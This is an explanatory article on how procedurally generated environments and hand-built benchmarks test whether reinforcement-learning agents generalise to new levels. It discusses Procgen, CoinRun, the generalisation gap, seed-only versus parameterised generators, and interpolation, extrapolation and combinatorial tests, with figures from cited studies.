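# Procedurally generated environments and hand-built benchmarks for testing whether agents generalise

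## What does it mean to test an agent's generalisation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot body. An agent generalises if it also does well in situations it never met in training. To test this, researchers run the agent on new levels, where a level is one instance of the environment with its own layout, objects and rules. In procedural generation, a program creates levels using rules and random choices, and it can produce millions of them. A hand-built benchmark is a fixed set of levels that people designed one at a time. Benchmark designers often try to combine the variety of generated levels with the control that hand-built ones offer.

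### Agents, episodes and returns

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto count as environment everything that the agent cannot change at will, which for a robot includes its own motors. At each time step the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and sends back a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy, written π. Many tasks break naturally into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze, and the environment resets after each one. In the simplest case the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode of T steps:

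G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. In a maze, designers often set a reward of −1 for every step before the exit. A 12-step escape then has a return of −12 and a 30-step escape a return of −30, so the agent does best by leaving quickly. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor just below 1. With a factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

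Researchers model a single environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a long time, "generalisation" in this field meant coping with unfamiliar states inside one environment. Coping with a different environment is a separate ability, as Murphy points out, and an agent that can handle unfamiliar states may lack it.

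### Skill and memory on the older benchmarks

For years the two standard benchmarks were the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games, and a set of locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where bodies walk, hop and swim. On both, researchers trained and tested the agent in the same environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with supervised learning, where testing on the training data would be a basic mistake.

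Atari shows how much can go wrong. The original console had no source of randomness, so each game began in the same state and the same button presses always led to the same result. A policy could therefore score well by replaying a memorised sequence without looking at the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested an algorithm built to do this, the Brute, which stores the histories it has tried and follows the best one found so far. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, the deep-learning agent that had made Atari famous as a testbed. They then added "sticky actions": at each step, with probability 0.25, the emulator repeats the previous action in place of the new one. The Brute collapsed to 308 points, while DQN slipped only to 3,123. (The Brute was no universal winner. Even without sticky actions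 it lost to DQN in three of the five games they tried.)

Sticky actions expose an agent that has memorised button presses, but they are less good at exposing one that has memorised the levels themselves. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) built mazes in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. In some experiments, they chose at random which objects were good in each maze. In the extreme case there was nothing general to learn, yet agents with small training sets still reached nearly the best possible training score, which they could only have done by memorising each maze. Testing on unseen mazes revealed this memorisation, which neither sticky actions nor random starting positions reliably prevented or detected.

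Working in the MuJoCo simulator, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, found that a walker which always started upright, close to its normal gait, learned to walk very well but fell over at a small push and could not get up. When they started some training episodes with the walker lying on the ground, it learned to stand up too. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, drove the joints with simple oscillators that ignore the body's state. The oscillators had about a dozen parameters and performed comparably to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, across five tasks, though they fell short of the strongest algorithm in the comparison. A respectable score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a policy responds to anything it senses.

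Testing an agent in the same environment it trained in can hide reliance on incidental cues as well as memorisation. In Atari's Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, and agents learn to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered the game so that the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent, and made similar changes to other games. Most of the changes make the game easier, so added difficulty would not explain a drop in score on those games. Human players, after 10 to 15 minutes of practice on the original, improved on 13 of 15 altered games. The best of the deep-learning agents in that comparison lost more than half its score on 10 of them.

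This design fault also appears in tests of AI systems that invent machine-learning algorithms. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that existing benchmarks generally score a new algorithm on the same problems the system developed it for.

### From one environment to a family of levels

To test on new levels, one needs a way to describe a whole family of them. The usual tool is the contextual Markov decision process. A context, written c, is whatever determines which level the agent gets: a random seed, an identifier in a list or a set of parameter values. Kirk and colleagues, building on a formulation by Ghosh and colleagues, in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), define the process as a list of nine items:

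M = (S, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s|c), p(c))

S, A and O are the sets of states, actions and observations. R is the reward function and T gives the transition probabilities. C is the set of all contexts, and p(c) is the probability of each one. The function φ maps the current state and context to the agent's observation, and p(s|c) is the distribution of starting states given context c. The context cannot change during an episode, so T gives probability zero to any move from c to a different c′. Each context therefore defines an ordinary MDP, M_c, which is one level. A traditional Atari benchmark is a special case where C has one member.

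The context may alter the starting layout, the physics, the appearance of things or the reward. Under the definition, the agent may or may not be able to observe it. If it cannot, it has to work out from experience what sort of level it is in, which it may never have learned to do in training. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must guess the label of an image and keep guessing until it is right. On a new image, agents trained by standard methods repeat the same wrong guess, presumably because they were rarely wrong on familiar images and so had little practice at responding to mistakes. Giving the agent the context directly can help, but *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as "no silver bullet", since some algorithms use the context better than others.

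A test requires a training context set C_train and a test context set C_test, both taken from C. Procgen, a suite of generated arcade games, uses 200 seeds for training and all seeds for testing. Let J(π, C′) be the expected return of policy π when contexts come only from the set C′, in proportion to their original probabilities. The test measures J(π, C_test). It is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training on the test contexts, although a policy with memory may still adapt within an episode.

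### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the average return on training levels minus the average return on test levels:

Gap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test)

Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels of ordinary mazes, without the scrambled rewards. The training score reached the optimum in every case, so only the test scores distinguished the agents. Test scores varied widely, rising with the number of training levels, and the agents trained on only 10 levels did badly in every type of maze. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a large gap between training and test performance as the typical outcome of maximising return on a limited number of training environments, even when training and test contexts come from the same distribution.

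An agent can have a gap of zero, however, because it has learned nothing. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for escaping a maze within 50 steps and 0 otherwise, and we compare three policies, using invented results. The first moves at random and escapes from 4% of both training and test levels, so its gap is 0. The second escapes from 60% of training levels and 58% of test levels, a gap of 0.02. The third escapes from 98% and 70%, a gap of 0.28. Ranking by gap puts the random policy first and the third policy last, even though the third is the best at escaping new mazes.

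The gap between training and test scores can also be zero for reasons unrelated to generalisation. If the training and test sets are identical, the gap is zero whatever the agent has memorised. If the test levels happen to be easier, that can cancel out a real failure to generalise. An agent can also show a gap without having made a mistake. For example, with a reward of −1 per step, a perfect maze-solver has a lower return in big mazes than in small ones. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the gap as the absolute difference between the two scores, which makes a gain on new tasks look the same as a loss. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging agents first by test performance and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to separate two agents with similar test scores. That seems right, provided the training score is reported too.

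### New levels of the same kind, or of a different kind

How much a test score proves also depends on where the test levels come from. *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (2016) used 1,000 random mazes for training and two further sets for testing, one of 1,000 unseen mazes of the same sizes and one of 1,000 larger mazes. The same-size test mazes come from the same distribution as the training mazes, and only the arrangement of walls and goals is new. An agent that does well in training but badly on this set has learned its training mazes rather than mazes of that type, and the obvious remedy is to train it on more of them.

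The larger mazes come from a different distribution, so training on more small mazes is not guaranteed to help with them. Sometimes what the agent learned does carry over. In *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent trained on 100 mazes between 5×5 and 13×13 cells found more than 90% of the targets in mazes bigger than any it had seen. Often, though, performance falls as the test task moves away from the training task, which *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* plots for Cartpole, a pole-balancing task. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) studies an especially demanding version, in which the agent trains in a single context and is tested in others. No method can generalise beyond its training distribution for every conceivable family of levels, so any method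 needs some assumption about what the training and test levels have in common.

### One maze in three forms

Whether a tester can set up such comparisons depends on how the environment produces its levels. Suppose the task is to cross a small grid maze to the exit. The factors of variation are the ways in which levels can differ, which here are size, number of locked doors, exit colour and wall layout.

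In the seed-only form, the tester gives the program a number, called a seed. The program randomly sets the maze's size, doors, colour and walls, but the same seed always produces the same maze. The tester controls only how many seeds to train on and which to hold back. The maze generator in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) works this way, setting each maze's layout and its size, from 3 to 25 cells across.

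In the parameterised form, the tester can ask for a 15×15 maze with two doors and a green exit, and let the seed determine only the walls. With one line of code, the tester can then train on sizes up to 13 and test on 15, keeping everything else unchanged. Environments vary in how many factors they let the tester set. Memory Maze, from *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022), comes in four sizes from 9×9 to 15×15 and randomises the layout and objects within each.

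In a hand-built benchmark, a person draws the maze. The designer can put a dead end right beside the exit to trap an agent that just heads towards the goal, or make a second maze that differs from the first by one wall. This takes labour, which limits the number of tasks. Goldie and colleagues list five manually created suites of research tasks for AI agents, with between 7 and 75 tasks each, while their own generator can produce roughly 100 billion.

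| Form | Context | What the tester chooses | What the tester does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-only | A seed | The number of training seeds, and which seeds to hold back | Size, doors, exit colour and walls |
| Parameterised | Size, doors and exit colour, plus a seed | The range of each exposed factor, separately for training and test | Whatever the seed still decides, here the walls |
| Hand-built | A name or number in a list | Every cell of every maze | Little within a level, but design time limits the number of levels |

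Procedural generation covers both the seed-only and the parameterised maze, since a program makes the levels in each. However, usage of the term varies. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this broad meaning but reserve "procedural content generation" for environments where the researcher picks only a seed, and their well-known criticism of it applies to those environments. The same generator can also be used in more than one way. The generator by Goldie and colleagues builds each task from a short configuration file, which a user can fill in deliberately or at random. They also designed a small fixed set of its tasks by hand to serve as the test.

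## What does procedural generation add to a test?

Procedural generation gives a tester as many new levels as the test needs, all from a population that the generator's code defines. In 2018 and 2019, researchers used such levels to show that agents with excellent training scores had often learned little that carried over to new levels. How much the levels vary depends on the generator, not on how many levels it produces.

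### Generated levels for four arcade games

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues wrote level generators for four simple video games that already had five hand-designed levels each. In Zelda, the player finds a key and leaves through a door while fighting off enemies. In Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers. In Boulderdash and Solarfox, the player collects gems or diamonds without getting killed. Each generator had a difficulty setting from 0 to 1 and could produce roughly 10⁸ different levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty.

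In Zelda, they compared agents that trained on one hand-designed level, on four of them, or on a new generated level in every episode. Some of the agents with generated levels trained at a fixed difficulty. For others the difficulty started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. These are some of the average scores after 60 million steps of training:

| Training levels | Score on hand-designed level 0 | Score on hand-designed level 4 | Score on generated levels, difficulty 1 |
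|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed level 0 | 6.97 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Hand-designed levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Generated, difficulty 1 | 2.40 | −0.62 | 3.56 |
| Generated, adaptive difficulty | 2.67 | 0.96 | 4.28 |
| (Random play) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| (Maximum possible) | 8.00 | 8.00 | 6.87 |

The agent trained on level 0 nearly mastered it, but did worse than random play on three of the other four hand-designed levels. Training on generated levels led to much better scores on new generated levels. It helped less on level 4, where training on the four other hand-designed levels worked best.

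Results in the other games were mixed. In Frogs, agents that always trained at difficulty 1 never won a generated test level of that difficulty, while those trained with adaptive difficulty won 57%. Neither group won any of the five hand-designed levels. In Boulderdash, adaptive difficulty was counterproductive because the agents began losing at a difficulty of about 0.2 and so never practised on harder levels. The agents succeeded in Solarfox, with similar scores on generated and hand-designed levels, though that result comes from a single training run.

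Justesen and colleagues then compared the layouts of 1,000 generated levels per game with those of the hand-designed levels. All five hand-designed Boulderdash levels were very different from any generated level. One hand-designed Frogs level has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. But the other four Frogs levels resembled some generated ones, and the researchers could not fully explain why the agents failed on those too.

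### CoinRun and the number of training levels

CoinRun, the main environment in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, is a cleaner test of how many training levels an agent needs to generalise, because the training and test levels come from the same generator. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin gives the only reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the episode.

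The researchers made training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and trained every agent for the same 256 million steps, whatever the size of its set. They then measured success over 10,000 episodes on unseen levels, with no further training. One more agent got a new random level in every training episode, about 2 million in all. The researchers ran the whole experiment five times with each of two neural networks, an older one with three convolutional layers and a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved:

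| Training levels | Three-layer network, training | Three-layer network, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, IMPALA and the three-layer network both solved over 99% of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the gap between training and new levels shrank to about 2 percentage points for IMPALA but was still about 12 for the three-layer network. The number of training levels an agent needs to generalise therefore depends on the agent as well as on the game.

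The number of training levels needed to close the generalisation gap also varies between games. In the same researchers' random mazes, an IMPALA network with added memory still had a gap of 12 points after training on 16,000 levels, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 levels.

Measuring the gap between training and test scores let researchers try to shrink it. When agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels, several standard remedies for overfitting improved test scores, including penalising large network weights and masking random patches of the image. Making some of the agent's actions random during training helped more than any of these. These remedies had been rare in reinforcement learning, presumably because they bring no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same.

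### Procgen's sixteen games

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. In BigFish, the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. In Heist, the player searches a maze for coloured keys that open the locks around a gem. Every game uses the same image size and the same 15 actions, so one learning program can play them all.

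The generator controls the layout, the artwork, the positions of objects and game-specific details such as the number of traffic lanes in Leaper. Each game has an easy and a hard mode, which are different distributions of levels. Within each mode, difficulty varies widely from level to level.

In hard mode, the standard test of generalisation trains the agent on 500 levels, for 200 million steps in the original experiments. Easy mode uses 200 levels and 25 million steps, and needs about an eighth of the computing power. The training levels are a negligible part of the full distribution used for testing. To average across games, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each raw score R:

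R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min is the score of an agent trained without being able to see the game, and R_max is the highest possible score or an estimate of the best achievable one. On Heist's easy setting these are 3.5 and 10, so a raw score of 5 becomes a normalised score of 0.23.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game the agents overfitted strongly to small sets, and in some they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), which announced the suite, puts the number of levels needed before agents generalise to new ones at 500 to 1,000. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels raised the training score as well as the test score, whereas in supervised learning more data usually lowers the training score. The researchers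 attribute this to a varied set of levels acting as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others.

Another experiment imitated Atari by giving agents the same sequence of levels every time. Agents advanced to the next level after each success and went back to the start after a failure. They became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

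Larger IMPALA networks also learned faster and scored higher on unseen levels. These networks had two and four times as many channels in each layer, which gave them about 4 and 16 times as many parameters. The older three-layer network almost completely failed to train. In some games, even IMPALA's gap between training and unseen levels was small only because it did badly on both.

### Procgen results in 2025 and 2026

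Recent papers still use the original protocol. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the 200-level version, and *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) follows the 500-level version on four of the games. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) also uses Procgen, but it reports scores on the same 200 levels that the agents trained on, so its scores do not measure generalisation.

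Test scores have risen, partly through better network design. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) changed one step in the IMPALA network so that it averages each final feature map into a single number. The largest version scored 17% higher than IMPALA on unseen levels, with 35% fewer parameters. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) then gave both networks sharper images. In easy mode, most versions scored about 0.9 on the 200 training levels. On test levels, the best IMPALA agent reached 0.527 and the best Impoola agent 0.674, which was still 0.23 below its training score.

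An average across games can also hide a game in which training doesn't improve play on unseen levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with random play on the same levels. In Heist, after 25 million steps, the agents averaged 6.94 on training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play, and 3.00 on unseen levels, compared with 3.15 for random play. They had learned to solve many of the training levels, with no measurable benefit on new ones. Keshari tested only eight of the games and, for most runs, used less computing power than usual, but the Heist test score in the original Procgen experiments was also close to that of random play.

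Keshari found that scores also depend heavily on how the tester turns a policy into actions. A policy usually assigns a probability to each action, and the tester can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, agents trained for 8 million steps scored 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, compared with 1.17 for random play. Of the 11 Procgen codebases he examined that test on unseen levels, the test code in nine did not explicitly specify which method to use.

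Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, call Maze and Heist the hardest Procgen games for generalisation. They trained networks to imitate people playing 200 levels of each. Some players saw the whole maze, while others saw only the area around their character and had to explore. Networks that imitated the explorers did better on unseen levels, although both kinds of network received the whole maze as input. Better training data can therefore partly substitute for extra levels.

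*Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments* (Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed five general-purpose and robot-control models, including GPT-4.1, images from recorded expert play in Procgen and checked whether each model chose the expert's action. No model matched the expert more than about 27% of the time in any game. All five models are now old, and the test is a poor guide to how well they would have played. Keshari found that only 4 to 11 of Procgen's 15 actions have distinct effects in any one game, so a model could be marked wrong for choosing an action with the same effect as the expert's.

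### Fresh levels and a known population

Reusing a fixed set of test levels can inflate published results even if no agent trains on those levels and so has no chance to memorise them. Suppose researchers try 50 versions of an algorithm on the same 20 test levels and publish the best. Part of that version's score probably comes from quirks of those 20 levels. With a generator, the researchers can retest it on levels generated after they chose it.

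Accidental overlap is also unlikely. CoinRun has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible seeds. If a tester draws 16,000 training seeds and 10,000 test seeds at random, the chance that even one test seed is also a training seed is about 4%. (Two different seeds may still produce very similar levels, so the number of seeds overstates the number of distinct challenges.)

Random sampling also gives the test score a clear meaning, as an estimate of the agent's average performance over everything the generator can produce. If the agent's true success rate is p and the tester samples n levels independently, playing each once, the standard error of the estimate is

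SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an agent that solves 80% of all levels, the standard error of the measured success rate is 4 percentage points with 100 randomly sampled test levels and 0.4 points with 10,000. The standard error formula does not apply to 20 levels that a designer chose by hand, because they are not a random sample of any population.

Keshari compared two network designs on unseen Heist levels, testing the same trained agents on three random draws of 128 episodes each. The p-value for the difference between the designs ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so with samples this small, whether the result counted as significant by the usual standard depended on the draw. Testing on more levels reduces this error, but only more training runs can reduce the error from differences between runs.

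### More levels without more variety

A precise estimate of an agent's performance on one generator's levels can still be a poor predictor of its performance on other levels of the same game or task. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, tested this with a simulated wheeled robot that uses a laser scanner to navigate to a goal. They wrote four map generators. The "sparse" generator scatters obstacles in open space, the "maze" generator builds right-angled corridors, and the "graph" generator makes passages that meet at irregular angles. The fourth, Wave Function Collapse (WFC), fits tiles together into warehouses, caverns, labyrinths and obstacle fields.

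Four policies trained on one generator each, and a fifth trained on all four. Every policy had the same 100 million steps of training, with new maps every million steps, so none of the specialists was short of fresh levels. The researchers then tested each policy on 1,000 maps from every generator and averaged the success rates over three training runs:

| Trained on | Sparse maps | Mazes | Graph maps | WFC maps | Mean |
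|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Maze | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 66.8% |
| Graph | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| WFC | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

A tester with only the sparse generator would have ranked the sparse specialist first, at 99.5%. Testing on another million sparse maps would have made that figure more precise, but the tester still wouldn't have learned that the robot crashes in 96.7% of mazes, where it drives straight towards the goal and into a wall. On open ground, the maze specialist tends to overshoot the goal and then circle it until time runs out.

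Transfer was also uneven. The maze specialist solved 84.6% of sparse maps, while the sparse specialist solved 3.3% of mazes. Among the specialists, the one trained on WFC maps did best on the other generators' maps, probably because WFC makes several kinds of layout. The policy trained on all four generators had the highest average, and it matched or came within half a point of every specialist on that specialist's own maps. All the policies had the same amount of training, so these differences came from the kinds of map they trained on.

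This policy had trained on all four kinds of map in the test, so its 91.5% average does not show that it can handle a fifth kind. Its weakness in mazes is also not due only to its training maps. In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues trained new policies on all four generators and changed what the robot could remember or observe. The basic version solved 70.3% of mazes, a version with memory solved 81.0%, and a version that received directions from a route planner solved 98.8%.

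Some of the policies also ran on a real robot. The policy trained on all four generators got through a room cluttered with tables, traffic cones and footballs, none of which had appeared in its training. But in a maze-like layout, it drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal.

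## What is lost when levels are chosen only by random seed?

Jestel and colleagues could see where their robot failed because they kept their four map generators separate. If a single random seed had also picked the kind of map, the policy trained on sparse maps would have scored 50.7%, its average across the four kinds, and the researchers would not have known that it crashed in nearly every maze.

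Kirk and colleagues object in general to seed-only generation in their 2021 survey, revised in 2023. They argue that with seeds alone, the tester can meaningfully vary only the number of training levels and gets no list of what each level contains.

### Three ways to use a list of seeds

Seeds have no useful order, since level 17 need not resemble level 18 any more than it resembles level 90,000. The tester therefore has no reason to hold back one group of seeds rather than another, and the natural test set is the full distribution of levels or a random sample of it. That leaves three protocols, which differ in how many levels the agent trains on.

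The hardest protocol trains the agent on one level and tests it on all of them. Kirk and colleagues found no seed-only benchmark that uses it, probably because it is too difficult. An agent trained on one level of the dungeon game NetHack may meet monsters and objects in the test that it has never seen, so a low score would be expected.

Procgen's protocol trains agents on a small set of levels and tests them on the full distribution, which can expose memorisation and show how many levels an agent needs to generalise. *Rogue-Gym* (2019), which uses levels from the dungeon game Rogue, tried 10, 20 and 40 training seeds. With 10 or 20, the standard agent got worse at new dungeons as training went on, a typical sign of overfitting. With 40, that decline disappeared.

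In the remaining protocol, the agent trains on every seed except a few held back for testing. Researchers commonly use it with the full game of NetHack and with MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds. The agent rarely sees the same level twice, so a good score shows that it has learned the game as the generator presents it rather than memorised levels. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weak test of generalisation, but they would like it to become standard throughout reinforcement learning because testing an agent in the environment where it trained is even weaker.

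Each protocol gives a test score for a given number of training levels, but the score does not show which features of a level made the agent fail. The CoinRun results, for instance, do not show which obstacles the older, three-layer network failed on. Some generators also offer a coarse setting, such as Procgen's easy and hard modes, but switching modes can change many features of a level at once.

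### Testing inside and outside the training range

A parameterised environment allows more precise questions. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with two factors of variation, friction and gravity. In every training level, at least one of the two is fixed at 1, while the other can take any value from 0.5 to 1. The agent therefore practises with low friction and with low gravity, but never with both. The tester can then choose among several kinds of test level:

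| Friction | Gravity | Type of test | What is new to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation | Neither value, nor the combination |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation | The combination |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Combinatorial interpolation | The combination |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation | The friction value, and so the combination |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation | Both values |

Interpolation tests the agent within the range it trained on, and extrapolation tests it outside that range. Combinatorial interpolation pairs values that the agent has trained on separately but never together. An agent might fail such a test because it learned one adjustment for low friction and another for low gravity, and the two interfere.

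The tester can also choose levels that narrow down the cause of a failure. If the agent fails with friction at 0.2 and gravity at 0.5, the cause could be the unfamiliar friction or changing both settings at once. Setting friction to 0.2 and leaving gravity at 1 would test the friction alone.

Now suppose the same environment accepted only a seed and drew both values at random between 0.5 and 1. A few hundred training seeds would cover most of the possible combinations, so nearly every test level would require only interpolation. The tester could not keep any combination out of training, and could not try a friction of 0.2 because the program never produces it.

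The survey's definition of combinatorial interpolation does not quite fit its own example. It places these tests inside the convex hull of the training levels, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Here the hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, so the survey's example pairs, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), both lie outside it. They do fit the simpler definition, an unseen combination of values that each occurred in training. Researchers who report such a test should say which definition they used, since points outside the triangle are further from the training levels and may well be harder.

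Friction and gravity are numbers, so a test value can lie between or outside the training values, but colours and game modes have no natural order. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered factor to be the easiest test, followed in order of difficulty by new combinations that involve an unordered factor, extrapolation along an ordered factor, and an entirely new value of an unordered factor.

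Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran tests of this kind on six simulated control tasks. Each task had a version with default physics, a version that drew each parameter at random from a range around its default, and an "extreme" version that drew each parameter from just outside that range. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the default joint friction was 0.8, the random range was 0.5 to 1.1, and the extreme values were 0.2 to 0.5 and 1.1 to 1.4. The researchers counted successes, such as walking 20 metres, instead of adding up rewards, because a heavier robot uses more energy, which lowers its reward even if it walks just as well.

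The table gives success rates for PPO and A2C, another standard learning algorithm. "Default" means training and testing with the default physics, and "interpolation" means training and testing in the random range. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of the success rates in three tests, where agents go from default to random, default to extreme, and random to extreme physics.

| Algorithm and tasks | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
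|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, all six tasks | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO, all six tasks | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| PPO, Hopper only | 85.5% | 39.7% | 10.4% |

The two algorithms were practically tied with the default physics but 15 points apart on extrapolation, which the default test could not have shown.

However, the extreme version moves every parameter out of range together, so Hopper's collapse could be due to motor power, body density, friction or some mixture of them. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses a more informative design. In one task, the agent has to swing a ball into a cup, with adjustable gravity and string length. Some tests vary one factor and hold the other at its default, some vary both, and a mixed set takes one factor outside its training range while the other stays inside. *Before We Adapt* (2026)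 likewise makes controlled changes to the physics to find out which factors stop an agent from reusing what it has learned.

### Why tests of new combinations need a list of factors

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new arrangements of familiar parts. Kirk and colleagues discuss several forms of it, using the example of a block-stacking agent. Combinatorial interpolation tests systematicity, the ability to recombine known parts, for instance by stacking familiar blocks in a new configuration. Productivity, a form of extrapolation, is the ability to go beyond the sizes or lengths seen in training, for instance by building a taller stack.

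*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), which studies labelled data and not agents, defines a compositional test formally. Let G be the factors that matter for the task. The test requires that

supp P_train(G) ∩ supp P_test(G) = ∅

Here supp P(G) is the set of all combinations of those factors with non-zero probability, so the condition is that no combination occurs in both training and test. If size, shape and object colour matter, a small blue cube belongs in the test only if the training data contains no small blue cubes. The colour of the wall behind the cube makes no difference. The condition also allows a test cube in a colour that never occurred in training, so testing recombination also requires that each size, shape and object colour in the test occurred in training.

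Nobody can check either condition without a list of the factors and their values in each level. Suppose a generator uses random seeds to create levels that each contain one object, with one of 10 shapes and one of 10 colours, all equally likely. After 200 training levels, the chance that a particular combination has never appeared is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. On average, the agent has therefore missed about 13 of the 100 combinations, but the tester doesn't know which ones. About 87% of the test levels contain a combination the agent has already seen, so the average test score mostly measures performance on familiar combinations. With 500 training levels, the agent has usually missed one combination or none.

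When researchers know the factors, they can decide which combinations to hold back. *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments* (2025) trained agents to follow instructions that combined a determiner or preposition with a shape. Training included every determiner and preposition, but only some of their pairings with shapes. Agents that had reached 80% success in training then succeeded at least 76% of the time on the held-out pairings. Because these pairings were absent from training, the researchers could conclude that the agents were recombining what they knew, which the same score on randomly seeded levels would not have justified.

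Such tests are still uncommon in some areas. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) reviews the available environments and reports finding no benchmark designed to test unseen combinations of the elements that make up a state.

### A weakness that the average hides

The cost of not knowing the factors is easy to work out for a rare feature. The figures here are an illustration and assume that the levels are independent and that the agent plays each one once. An agent solves 80% of 1,000 random levels, so the standard error of its measured success rate is 1.3 percentage points. Now suppose that 2% of all levels contain a one-way door, and that this door cuts the agent's success rate from 80% to 50%. The effect on the total is

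0.02 × (80 − 50) = 0.6 points

This is less than half the standard error, so the tester cannot detect it. Testing on 100,000 levels would reduce the standard error to 0.13 points and show that the agent's true average is close to 79.4%. But the tester would have no separate average for levels without one-way doors to compare it with, and no reason to suspect the doors.

For the same reason, it is hard to reward progress on a specific weakness. If a new algorithm made one-way doors harmless, the average would rise from 79.4% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need about 70,000 independent levels per agent, though testing both agents on the same levels could reduce the number. Kirk and colleagues criticise seed-only benchmarks for not letting researchers study a specific bottleneck in isolation.

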